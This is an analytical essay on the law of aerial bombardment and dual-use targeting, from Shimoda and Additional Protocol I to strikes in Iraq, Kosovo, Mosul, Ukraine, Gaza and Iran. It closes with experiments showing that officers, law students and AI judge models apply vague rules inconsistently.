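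The rule excuses mistakes about the facts, such as where the enemy is, but not mistakes about what the law allows. Rendulic's acquittal does not help an officer who honestly thinks the law makes a whole city a military objective. With a word like "necessary", though, the two kinds of mistake are hard to separate, because deciding whether a fishing village has to burn depends both on where the enemy is and on how strictly one reads the word. If an air staff has gradually come to accept a loose reading, its officers will apply it honestly.

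### Shimoda and the atomic bombings

A Japanese court eventually ruled on Allied bombing. Falk recounts in *The Shimoda Case* that five people sued the Japanese government in May 1955 over injuries from the atomic bombs. They could not realistically sue the United States. They argued that the bombings had been unlawful and that the Japanese government owed them compensation because it had waived its citizens' claims in the 1951 peace treaty.

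In *Ryuichi Shimoda et al. v. The State* (1963), the District Court of Tokyo dismissed the claim for compensation but held that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law. The court began with the old distinction between defended and undefended cities, and counted a city as defended only if it was resisting an enemy trying to occupy it. Troops and guns in a city far from the fighting did not make it defended. The court therefore treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as undefended cities, where an attacker could lawfully bomb only military objectives.

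The judges then held that total war had not erased the difference between military and civilian targets. They accepted that bombing a whole area might be lawful where military objectives were packed closely together behind strong defences, but found that neither city fitted that description. They also held that it made no difference if the crews had aimed at a military objective, because the effects of a bomb that destroyed a whole city could not be confined to that objective. The judges also compared the bomb's effects with those of poison, which the Hague regulations prohibited.

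Japan's position had changed since the war. On 10 August 1945, in a protest reproduced in a German law report, *Urteil der 24. Zivilkammer des Landgerichts Tokio vom 7. Dezember 1963* (1964), it had denied that the whole of Hiroshima was a military objective. Portal had written the opposite about Essen. The protest also claimed that Hiroshima had no special military facilities, which was untrue, since the city had an army depot and a port. In the Shimoda case, the government argued that, viewed objectively, the bombing was not clearly illegal.

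The ruling has limited authority. It came from a district court in the country that had been bombed, the United States took no part, and no American official faced any consequence. But the judges used only pre-war law, including the 1923 draft, and easily found a rule that the bombings broke. Taylor's view that little law was left by 1945 is therefore at least open to dispute.

### What the 1977 Protocol settled

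The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect hospitals, prisoners and civilians in enemy hands, but they contain little on how an air force may bomb a city. In 1956 the ICRC drafted rules that would have banned area bombing, but governments did not adopt them. States agreed on a text in June 1977, the first Additional Protocol to the Conventions.

Article 52(2) gave "military objective" the binding definition it had lacked in 1939. An object qualifies only if it contributes to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use" and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Morale is not an object, so it cannot be a military objective. The bicycle works from the earlier example is no longer a target merely because an army could use bicycles. "Definite" rules out an advantage the attacker merely hopes for, but the article does not specify how large the advantage must be or how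 soon it must come. It also does not define how closely an object must be tied to the fighting to contribute to "military action", which became the most contested part of the definition after 1991.

Article 51(5)(a) addresses area bombing directly by prohibiting any bombardment that treats several "clearly separated and distinct" military objectives in a city, town or village as one. An air force may bomb a shell factory, a dockyard and a rail yard individually, but not the whole area that contains them. This rules out Portal's argument about Essen and the American orders of October 1944 on bombing German towns through cloud. What counts as "clearly separated" remains uncertain. If it means far enough apart for the attacker to hit them one at a time, an air force with poor aim may group targets that a more accurate one must attack separately.

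Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol made proportionality a treaty rule. The expected harm to civilians and their property must not be "excessive" compared with the military advantage anticipated, and only a "concrete and direct" advantage counts. Portal and Cherwell had both treated wrecked houses as a gain, but the Protocol would have required them to count the houses as harm. The article does not define "excessive". Because it refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, a court must judge the attacker's forecast rather than the result, much as the Hostages judges did in Rendulic's case.

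Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that will limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must also give an effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". This compromise settles the argument between the Coenca tribunal and von Elbe, since aircraft must give warning unless the attack depends on surprise. The duty to verify also counts against attackers who are ignorant of what they are hitting because they didn't check, whereas a test of honesty would favor them. How much checking the duty requires depends on how "feasible" is interpreted.

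Article 51(2) bans attacks on civilians and violence whose "primary purpose" is to terrorise them, so an attacker can still say that terror was a secondary purpose. Article 51(6) prohibits reprisals against civilians, so a government can no longer lawfully answer one illegal raid with another, as Britain did at Mannheim.

The two countries that had burned the most cities accepted these rules only in part. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. In 1987 President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", mainly because it extended the law of international wars to national liberation movements and gave some irregular fighters the status of soldiers. He did not object to the ban on area bombing. American governments have accepted distinction and proportionality as customary law, but without ratification they remain free to say how much of the rest of the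 Protocol binds them.

Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998 with a list of declarations. It interprets "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", and measures military advantage across "the attack considered as a whole", which lets a planner weigh the harm from one raid against the gain from a larger operation. It holds that commanders must decide on the information "reasonably available" to them, which restores the word "reasonably" missing from the Rendulic rule. It does not accept that the Protocol's new rules apply to nuclear weapons. If an enemy deliberately attacks British civilians, Britain reserves the right to take measures that Article 51 would otherwise prohibit, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The promises of 1939 were also conditional on the enemy's conduct.

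### Whether silence repealed the rule

Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the failure to prosecute bombing at Nuremberg did lasting damage to the principle of distinction. They call the process "judicial desuetudo", in which a rule lapses because an international court, under real or perceived political constraints, does not enforce it after massive violations. On their account, this failure legitimated the bombing after the fact, eroded the pre-war meaning of distinction, and led to the principle's downfall in the Protocol.

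States can hardly have repealed the rule in 1946 if the Protocol they adopted in 1977 stated it more precisely and outlawed area bombing. Between those dates, the Tokyo court applied the rule, and in 1968 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously affirmed the prohibition on attacking civilian populations as such. Governments also continued to act as though a rule existed. MacArthur's orders called every North Korean village a military installation, which would have been unnecessary if the law had allowed attacks on towns after 1945.

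The reply does not account for the more than three decades between the first Nuremberg trial and the Protocol, when the United States burned North Korea's cities without any court having held that burning Germany's or Japan's was a crime. Taylor, who knew the Nuremberg record well, argued in 1970 that there was no basis for charges over American bombing in North Vietnam, and he cited the lack of such charges against Germans and Japanese. This is direct evidence that the lack of charges influenced how at least one prominent lawyer read the law. It does not show that a conviction would have restrained MacArthur, whose superiors in Washington could have stopped him but did not.

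Whether the limits on bombing lapsed also depends on which rule is meant. The ban on making civilians the target survived, and so did the idea that a city is not a single objective. Article 25 had protected everything in an undefended town, but lawyers had begun to replace that rule long before Nuremberg. The Protocol keeps only a narrow version of it, for places near the fighting that are open to occupation by the enemy.

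Von Bernstorff and Mensching make a stronger case about what replaced the 1907 rule. Read literally, that rule would have spared a shell factory in an undefended city and everyone who lived near it. Under the Protocol, an air force may bomb the factory and knowingly kill some of the people living nearby, as long as the number is not excessive, and its own officers make the first estimate.

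## Strike records since 1991: the growth of the dual-use target

The 1977 definition of a military objective covers only objects that contribute to "military action", but the American armed forces soon set a wider rule. In 1980 a US Air Force handbook allowed commanders to attack economic targets that gave "only indirect support" to enemy operations, if the support was effective and they could foresee a definite military advantage. The US Navy included a similar rule in its 1989 handbook. Hathaway and colleagues quote both handbooks in their history of dual-use targeting.

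Parks gave such targets their new name in his 1990 guide. He argued that armed forces could lawfully attack objects with mixed uses even though this put civilians at risk. He also shifted the blame for civilian deaths, arguing that the defender and the civilians themselves were mainly responsible for avoiding them and that the attacker had "little or no responsibility". He drew mostly on examples from before the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to check their targets and take care to spare civilians, but the United States had not ratified the Protocol.

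### Iraq's power grid in 1991

When a US-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush left most targeting decisions to the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq's electricity system, bridges, oil plants and media facilities. Planners normally scheduled attacks on known dual-use facilities for the night, when fewer people would be inside. They also targeted switching stations instead of generators so that Iraq could restore its electricity supply after the war, according to Shue and Wippman (2002), in *Limiting Attacks on Dual-Use Facilities Performing Indispensable Civilian Functions*.

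The coalition's planners gave much less weight to what would happen once the power failed. Iraq needed electricity to purify water, treat sewage and run hospitals. J. W. Crawford, a US Navy commander whom Shue and Wippman quote, attributed more than 70,000 civilian deaths to the destruction of the grid. In Baghdad, by his account, the loss of infrastructure killed thirty times as many civilians as the direct effects of the war. Parks blamed much of the lasting damage on United Nations sanctions and on Saddam Hussein, who gave repairs a low priority and used the suffering to turn opinion against the sanctions. Proportionality made the coalition answerable only for harm it could foresee, but contaminated water is a foreseeable result of cutting off a modern city's electricity.

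Some planners may have wanted that pressure on civilians. Matthew Waxman, in a study for the US Air Force, found that civilian deprivation was "to some degree" an intended part of the strategy to make the Iraqi government give in. If so, the coalition was partly pursuing the same aim as Portal in 1942, but with bombs accurate enough to spare houses.

### Kosovo and the threshold of twenty deaths

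In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. As the war went on, NATO added refineries, factories, a hydroelectric plant and chemical works to its targets, which it described as serving both civilians and the army. On 23 April it bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade, killing sixteen people. NATO said the building was part of the military communications network, but also objected to the station's propaganda. Propaganda alone would be a weak ground for an attack under the 1977 definition, since it can support a war without contributing to military action.

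Some allies doubted that the broader targets the Americans wanted were lawful. When they objected, the United States set up a separate approval process. Hathaway and colleagues report that the commanding general could approve operations expected to kill fewer than twenty civilians but needed higher authority for the rest.

The threshold of twenty deaths determined who judged a strike and was never a legal limit. Legally, nineteen deaths might be excessive for a minor road bridge, while twenty-five might be acceptable for a headquarters directing the war. Below the threshold, the officer running the campaign could decide alone, and the governments with the strongest doubts no longer had a say in American strikes.

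The General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, complained after the war that allied restrictions had lengthened it by keeping aircraft away from roads, bridges and fuel stores. The complaint is good evidence that a reviewer with a veto had some effect. Peter Rowe, a British lawyer whom Shue and Wippman quote, therefore went too far when he concluded that commanders attacked whatever they wished and that he could find no evidence of the legal definition restraining them.

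### Oil and cash as targets

In 2009 Congress wrote the wider American rule into a law on military commissions, which covers objects that contribute to an opponent's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". The law openly replaced the phrase "military action" in the 1977 definition with these broader words. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual instead keeps the 1977 definition almost word for word, but counts war-sustaining industries among the objects that can meet it.

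The United States applied this reading on a large scale against ISIS, the armed group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and paid for its war partly by selling oil. An American-led coalition bombed wells, refineries and tanker trucks, and a video it published shows an attack on 168 trucks. In January 2016 it began bombing the group's cash as well, and by September 2017 it had struck at least 36 financial targets, most of them in the Iraqi city of Mosul, including a cash store said to hold about $150 million. An early strike hit a bank in east Mosul that ISIS had taken over but that residents said civilians still used. It killed Akram Jawad al-Naemi, who lived nearby, and injured at least seven other people.

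In some of the oil strike records that Hathaway and colleagues examined, officers expected to kill one civilian driver per truck and judged this "not excessive" compared with the advantage of depriving ISIS of the trucks. Crews often fired warning shots first, but some drivers ran and then returned to their trucks after the weapons had been launched.

A depot that fuels tanks is a military objective under any interpretation. A bank's link to the fighting is less direct, because its money has an effect only after someone spends it on weapons. Critics of the "war-sustaining" argument, which would make the bank a target because it helps fund the war, object that it would also let an attacker bomb any business that pays tax to the enemy. Experts who drafted manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace considered the argument and rejected it.

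Its defenders cite the American Civil War, when Union forces burned raw cotton because it was the Confederacy's main export and paid for its weapons. They also argue that the second half of the definition, which requires an attacker to expect a definite military advantage, rules out income that the enemy could easily replace or that nobody can trace to its military action. That would protect most shops and bakeries. But the attacker decides how easily the enemy could replace the income, usually from intelligence that nobody else sees.

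### What 32,376 recorded targets show

The war against ISIS also produced the fullest public record of an air force's targets. Hathaway and colleagues collected more than 1,000 press releases in which the coalition listed its strikes between October 2014 and December 2018. They used software to pick out the words that named targets, then sorted these by hand into fifteen categories. One category covered military personnel, equipment and facilities, and the other fourteen covered things with civilian uses, such as bridges, homes and oil wells. The dataset has 9,611 entries and 32,376 targets.

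The researchers compared this public account with more than 1,300 internal assessments of alleged civilian casualties and over 190 strike videos. Khan, a reporter, had obtained the assessments by suing the Defense Department and had visited many of the sites. Revkin had interviewed people who worked in offices and factories under ISIS and, with Iraqi colleagues, had surveyed 1,458 residents of Mosul.

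Targets that were plainly military formed the largest category. Among the others, vehicles were the most common in both Mosul and Raqqa, the Syrian city that ISIS treated as its capital, followed by transport links. Homes came third in Mosul, and oil installations third in Raqqa. The coalition destroyed all five of Mosul's main bridges to stop ISIS moving supplies. This also helped trap civilians in the west of the city during the last months of the battle. "Terrain" appears as a target more than 300 times.

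Hospitals, schools and mosques do not appear in the press releases at all, and prisons appear only once. The coalition hit all of these, but described them by their supposed military use:

| What the coalition hit | How it described the target in public | What other evidence added |
|---|---|---|
| Main water-treatment plant, Qayyarah, 2015 | Car-bomb factory | ISIS stored explosives there, but the plant still supplied the town |
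| Mosul electricity department, 2015 | Factory for improvised bombs | The coalition twice rejected reports of civilian deaths, then accepted that it had killed eighteen people |
| Hospital complex, Mosul, 2017 | ISIS headquarters building | Surveillance had shown children there in the week before the strike |
| School housing displaced families near Raqqa, 2017 | ISIS headquarters and weapons store | The coalition first denied harming civilians, then accepted that it had killed forty |

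In March 2017 an American special operations unit hit the Tabqa Dam in Syria with three 2,000-pound bombs. Dams were in the most protected category of the coalition's no-strike list, and military engineers had advised against attacking this one. The unit avoided the usual vetting by calling the strike an emergency act of self-defence, but coalition records mention no enemy fire and list the targets as "terrain denial". The bombs started a fire in the control room and disabled equipment, and the reservoir began to rise. Engineers got in to make repairs only because the two sides secretly agreed to pause the fighting. The no-strike list was strict as written, but the unit that wanted to attack also decided whether there was an emergency.

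These files only partly support the worry that the label "dual-use" makes attackers less reluctant to strike. Officers seldom acknowledged a target's civilian use and weighed it. More often they recorded that ISIS was the only user, sometimes contrary to their own intelligence. The coalition's main failure in these cases was in checking facts, which the law already required. A stricter definition of a military objective would not have corrected it.

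Hathaway and her co-authors acknowledge that the press releases name the intended target, not what the bombs hit, and became vaguer over time. They took each description at face value, so a school described as a headquarters counts as purely military. For this reason they regard their dual-use totals as conservative. But their method can also overcount dual-use targets, because they counted every vehicle as dual-use unless the release identified it as military, and vehicles appear more than 3,000 times. A pickup truck carrying only fighters could therefore be counted as dual-use, although it is an ordinary military target even if farmers drive the same model.

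The casualty assessments have a different bias. Officers wrote them only after someone alleged harm, so they contain little information about strikes that went as planned. Because the dataset covers only four years of one war, it also cannot show whether dual-use targeting had grown since 1991.

### One flat in thirty

Hathaway and colleagues use the example of a block of thirty flats to show why the definition of the target matters. An armed group stores weapons in one flat, and civilians live in the rest. American and Israeli military lawyers treat the whole block as a single military objective. When they assess proportionality, they count the civilians an attack would kill or injure and the damage to neighbouring buildings. They don't count the loss of the other 29 homes, because only damage to civilian objects counts and they no longer class the block as a civilian object.

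If four people live in each of those 29 flats and they all leave after the attacker phones a warning, expected deaths fall to zero. If the neighbouring buildings are also far enough away, the attacker has almost nothing left to weigh against the value of destroying the weapons store, even though 116 people will lose their homes. The warning is still worth giving because it saves their lives.

In May 2021, Israel destroyed the twelve-storey Al-Jalaa Tower in Gaza after a one-hour warning. The tower contained flats and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel said that Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, occupied several floors, and that it could not destroy only those floors.

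Michael Schmitt, the scholar of military necessity, defended the legal reasoning the next month in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021), published in Articles of War, the online forum of the Lieber Institute at West Point. He argued that the law divides objects only into military objectives and civilian objects, and that proportionality protects only civilian objects. The ICRC agrees that the whole block is a military objective but wants attackers to count the damage to its civilian parts. In his view, this contradicts the plain text of the law and would encourage fighters to hide in large civilian buildings. He reported, from long experience with armed forces around the world, that many read the rule as the Americans do. Denmark's manual adopts the same reading, but as a matter of policy Danish forces count civilian parts that are particularly important to the people who use them.

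Hathaway and her co-authors, like Schmitt, insist that there are only two categories. The disagreement depends on what counts as an "object", which the treaty does not define. If the whole building is one object, Schmitt is right that the attacker need not count damage to the other flats, but if each flat is a separate object, the others remain civilian and the attacker must count it.

Schmitt is uneasy about the orthodox result, which he thinks could permit attacks whose harm to civilians far outweighs their military value. He proposes that a force able to locate and hit the one flat would have to treat the others as civilian objects. Otherwise, it could treat the block as one target. He acknowledges that he knows of no state that has adopted this reading. Its advantage is that it becomes stricter as weapons improve. But an attacker would have an incentive to say that it did not know which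 flat held the weapons, so somebody would have to check how hard it had looked.

The whole-building reading is not a clear case of interpretive drift. Schmitt understands that the United States has always held it, and Hathaway and her co-authors do not show that the country used to count the other flats.

### A higher bar for water and power

Shue and Wippman found the same gap in the rules on power stations. They imagine a country with two plants side by side, one supplying the army and the other civilians. An attacker who bombs the army's plant must count the damage to the civilian one. A second country has a single plant that supplies both. Bombing it harms civilians just as much, but on the strict reading the attacker has damaged no civilian object.

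One remedy is to count the harm that follows from a loss of power when judging whether a strike is proportionate. Schmitt would count foreseeable illness or starvation as "injury", but he does not consider losing the use of a building "damage". The Pentagon's manual likewise counts the loss of power at a connected hospital, though it excludes more remote harm.

Shue and Wippman would also have planners add up the harm from a whole series of attacks. A grid can reroute electricity, so hitting one station may gain very little, and planners justify each strike by the combined effect of all the strikes. If they add up the advantage, it is only fair to add up the harm too.

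Shue and Wippman doubt that proportionality would restrain anyone, because officers can nearly always claim that the military advantage outweighed the harm to civilians. They therefore propose that an attack on a facility civilians need to survive, such as a plant that powers drinking-water pumps, should be lawful only if the military advantage is "compelling", not merely "concrete and direct". Under this rule, an air force that wanted to disable a radar would normally have to bomb the radar itself or cut its power briefly. NATO sometimes cut power briefly in 1999 by dropping carbon filaments that short-circuited Yugoslav power lines. Shue and Wippman do not propose a complete ban, because destroying power stations may sometimes shorten a war.

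The attacker would still decide what was compelling, much as commanders under the Hague regulations decided what necessity "imperatively demanded". The proposal is more useful in making the attacker look for alternatives. A court could find out whether aircraft were available to bomb the radar itself, though it would struggle to say how many deaths disabling the radar was worth.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

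According to the Pentagon's manual, power stations are generally important enough to a state's military functions to qualify as military objectives. In November 2022, after Russian missiles hit Ukraine's grid, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that "the deliberate targeting of the civilian power grid" was a war crime when it caused excessive damage and unnecessary suffering.

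The two positions are compatible, because the manual deals with whether a power station can be a target, and Milley was also talking about the scale of the harm. Researchers identified 223 Russian strikes on Ukraine's power infrastructure in seven months, and millions of people lost electricity, water or heat in winter. But Milley's argument works only if losing heat and water counts as civilian harm, and American planners had given such effects little weight in Iraq. President Putin said in April 2024 that striking a power station in Kyiv affected Ukraine's military industry "in a very direct way", and an American officer could have defended bombing Baghdad's electricity supply in the same terms.

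In Gaza, where Israel has fought Hamas since October 2023, the whole-building reading has had severe effects because fighters, tunnels and families are close together in densely built areas. Israel destroyed a residential block in the Jabalya refugee camp and said it was aiming at a Hamas commander in the tunnels underneath. Hathaway and colleagues report that by early May 2025 the World Health Organization had recorded 686 attacks on health facilities, with damage to at least 33 of Gaza's 36 hospitals. Israel said that Hamas was using the hospitals. The Associated Press found that, in the cases it investigated, Israel had presented little or no evidence of a significant Hamas presence.

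Israel, which has also used AI to find targets in Gaza, replies that outsiders have only some of the facts and that no state has to disclose its intelligence. Mark Lattimer, director of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, writes in *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) that this answer may defeat scrutiny of a single strike but is harder to maintain for a long pattern of strikes.

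During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States threatened to attack Iranian power plants and bridges, and on 2 April it destroyed the B1 bridge at Karaj. Israel struck energy sites including the South Pars gas field. Former senior American military lawyers argued that commanders could judge installations case by case, but that comprehensive attacks on such infrastructure would be clearly illegal. Treating a country's whole grid as one target resembles Portal's treatment of Essen, on a larger scale.

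Lattimer also warns commanders that a wide reading may not protect them. The International Criminal Court has held that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it was also aimed at a military objective. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that some apparently disproportionate attacks could support an inference that civilians were the real target. A commander who left the civilian damage out of the proportionality assessment would have no calculation to show in reply. But few commanders have faced such a court, and Lattimer reports that Israel and some American officials now favour a test of what the attacker personally intended. That test would bring back the weakness of the Rendulic judgment.

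### The ratchet argument

Hathaway and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which armed forces treat each wider reading of what counts as a military target as a precedent for the next war. They trace this from strikes on Iraq's power grid in 1991 to later strikes on factories in Yugoslavia and banks in Mosul. They do not claim that this has changed customary law, since only a few states have endorsed the practice.

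Their best evidence that governments use one another's conduct as precedent concerns oil. France, Russia and Britain all justified their 2015 strikes on ISIS oil by pointing to the money it raised. In November 2016 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, Jennifer O'Connor, cited those strikes as precedent in defending American ones.

The evidence on electricity is weaker. A US Air Force major wrote in 1994 that power had been a critical target in every war since the Second World War, so treating it as a target did not begin in 1991. American planning also became more restrained for a time. Shue and Wippman note that early plans for the 2003 invasion of Iraq aimed to limit damage to infrastructure to make the country easier to rebuild.

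Other states have resisted the wider readings or withdrawn from them. Several NATO members refused in 2008 to attack Afghan poppy production, although the drug trade was paying for the insurgency. New Zealand removed indirect economic targets from its military manual in 2017. Court decisions have been mixed. The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officials over the attacks on Ukraine's grid. In 2013 judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that Croat forces had acted disproportionately when they destroyed the Old Bridge at Mostar, because this cut residents off from food and medicine, but appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2017 on grounds of military necessity.

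The word "ratchet" describes the range of things the United States has bombed better than it describes the country's view of the law. The US Air Force claimed a right to attack indirect economic support in 1980, long before the United States bombed banks in Mosul. Much of the restraint between those two points was a matter of policy, as Britain's had been in 1938. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan told planners to consider the indirect effects of attacks, but stated that the law did not require any of its measures. By 2025 the Trump administration had signalled that it would reverse this work, which it could do without reinterpreting any legal rule.

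## Experiments on how people apply vague limits

Two officers seldom have to judge the same attack, so strike records rarely show whether they would have judged it differently. Researchers can test this by giving many people the same written case and comparing their answers.

### How many deaths are "excessive"

In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how people apply the rule of proportionality. According to *Study Reveals*, the Israel Democracy Institute's summary of the research, they surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

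The researchers checked whether participants agreed with one another, adjusted their answers to the relevant facts, and resisted bias. The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract and responded to the relevant facts better than the lay participants did. But neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves.

People can understand the rule and still disagree this much. Suppose one officer would accept two civilian deaths to destroy a weapons store and four to destroy a headquarters, while another would accept 20 and 40. Both give more weight to the more valuable target, and both can explain the principle correctly, but they differ tenfold on what it permits. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described what was missing as the coefficient that converts military value into a number of permitted deaths, which he had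 hoped the experts could supply.

The institute also reports large differences between Americans and others, among academics as well as officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Daniel Statman, who worked on the study and helped to draft the Israeli army's ethical code, described the Israelis as far less tolerant than their "international counterparts", although the only other officers surveyed were American. Answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how either army fights.

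A philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. That may be too pessimistic, since people who disagree about whether five deaths or fifteen are acceptable may still agree that five hundred are not. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, argued more usefully that, since nobody agrees on the number, the rule should focus on what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Article 57 of the 1977 Protocol already imposes duties before an attack, and it is easier for an outsider to check whether somebody looked at the surveillance footage than to judge whether twelve deaths were too many.

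### Hawks, doves and a stricter test

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an earlier experiment on how far politics might explain such disagreement. In summer 2013, researchers asked 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law, to judge a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. Each read one of sixteen versions of the plan, which combined four aims with four levels of risk to people's rights.

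The experts were 20 percentage points more likely to call the plan proportional if it was meant to prevent an attack rather than punish one, and about 24 points more likely if the suspects' car was outside the city. But the likely severity of the attack to be prevented made no measurable difference. This is odd, because a proportionality judgment is supposed to weigh an operation's benefit against its harm.

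Political outlook mattered more than any of these facts. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that hawks would approve the plan 91 per cent of the time, people in the political centre 78 per cent and doves 52 per cent. Hawks started out more willing to approve, but the researchers found no sign that they responded to the facts differently from doves. Political outlook could not be assigned at random, so its link with approval is a correlation. Hawks may also have made different assumptions about things the plan left out, such as how good the intelligence was.

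The same experiment offers a partial test of whether more detailed rules help. The usual test in the law of war asks only whether the expected harm is acceptable given the military benefit. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court adopted a fuller test for targeted killings, which also asks whether the aim is worthy, whether the means will work and whether a less harmful alternative, such as an arrest, is available. Approval was 75.9 per cent on the usual test and 45.2 per cent on the full one. (The article also gives the drop as 24 points, which does not match those percentages.)

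A drop was inevitable, because the researchers calculated both results from the same answers and a plan passed the full test only if it also passed the usual one. More interestingly, the full test was stricter for both hawks and doves, but the gap between them did not narrow and may have widened slightly.

This falls short of comparing a vague standard with a precise rule, because the added questions used open words like "worthy". No participant had to apply a fixed number, such as the threshold of twenty expected deaths that sent American strikes in Kosovo to a higher authority. People could probably apply a number more uniformly, but they would still have to estimate how many civilians a bomb would kill, and they could skew that estimate instead.

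### Law students and the text of statutes

Disagreement about proportionality might come from the difficulty of weighing lives against military gains. Experiments on ordinary statutes suggest that preferences also affect how people read words. For *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani gave more than 1,500 American law students short descriptions of real disputes. In one, a drug dealer had offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and the question was whether he had "used" a firearm, which would lengthen his sentence.

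The students interpreted the text and reported which side they would like to win as a matter of policy, in an order varied by the researchers, who told them to set that preference aside when interpreting the text. Some students chose the reading that they thought best fitted the ordinary meaning, while others chose the one they thought the drafters intended or ordinary readers of English would prefer.

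The clearest results came from a case about a man who had sold pornographic videotapes of a girl under 18. The students had to decide whether "knowingly" in the statute meant he must have known she was a minor. Among students asked for their own view of the ordinary meaning, the share who chose the defendant's reading ranged from 16 to 89 per cent, depending on which side they wanted to win. Among those asked what ordinary readers would think, the share was between 57 and 63 per cent, whichever side they preferred.

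Asking about the drafters' intent did not have this effect, perhaps because students imagined legislators who shared their own views. In some of the other cases, preferences still made a clear difference even when students were asked about ordinary readers. In the videotape case, that question removed most of the influence of preference, but about two in five students still thought ordinary readers would choose the other reading.

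The ordinary reader's view also does not settle what the law is. In the gun case, most students thought ordinary readers would side with the defendant, but the Supreme Court had ruled for the government, six to three.

An earlier study by the same researchers, *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), asked whether a statute was ambiguous at all. Farnsworth and colleagues recount that students with strong policy preferences were much less likely to find it ambiguous, unless they were asked whether ordinary readers would. This is a problem for self-judging limits, because a ministry lawyer who badly wants a particular answer may think the text is clear and see no reason to ask for a second opinion.

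The researchers argue that preferences influenced the readings and not the reverse, because students' preferences stayed much the same whichever question they answered about the text, while the link between preference and reading changed. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, since the researchers did not assign preferences at random. Most of the students were also in their first semester. Earlier rounds found no significant difference between students at the start and end of their first year, which suggests that a little legal training does not help, but those rounds cannot show the effect of twenty years of practice. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) reports the same pattern, but appears to be the journal version of this work and not a replication.

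These students had nothing to gain from either reading, and most of them presumably believed they had put their preferences aside. A reviewer who asked only whether they were honest, as the judges did with Rendulic, would have to accept contradictory answers. Portal, by contrast, knowingly offered the government several descriptions of much the same raid in September 1940. The experiments are evidence that interpretations can drift without anyone intending it, but the British files contain little sign of such unintended drift.

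### Language models as readers

AI companies publish policies on how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These behaviour policies differ from usage policies, but both rely on words like "harm". Developers use language models to judge whether a response complies with a behaviour policy, so researchers can give several models the same policy and response and count how often their verdicts agree.

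In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three models check 5,000 responses against the whole Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent of them as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 per cent. Any two of the models agreed on between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of responses, but judges who flagged responses at random at those rates would agree about half the time. The three models scored 0.42 on kappa, a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

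In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The o3 judge rated this as compliant on the grounds that the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it as a violation on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. On a request about how banks assess loans, Claude was the more lenient judge. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. They had generated the scenarios to force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher.

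*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) had five openly available models apply 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution to real conversations, one rule at a time. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was more than 85 per cent. These figures look worse than the other study's figures for agreement between pairs because one dissenting model out of five is enough to count as disagreement.

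The five models tended to interpret rules broadly, according to purpose rather than exact wording. This does not necessarily make them more permissive, because a broad reading of a ban on harm prohibits more, even though a broad reading of "military objective" permits more.

Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, though the methods that worked varied by rule. He et al. also report that rewriting ambiguous rules made judgments more consistent. That experiment simulated different readers by having one model follow twelve methods of interpretation, so it is weaker evidence that independent readers would agree on the new wording.

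The rest of a document can also affect how an AI judge applies a rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models judged responses more leniently when they saw a rule within a full set than when they saw it alone. Depending on the model, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules. Many of the largest changes were on rules about style, such as being warm, but the models also became more lenient about some of the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules, including one about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy.

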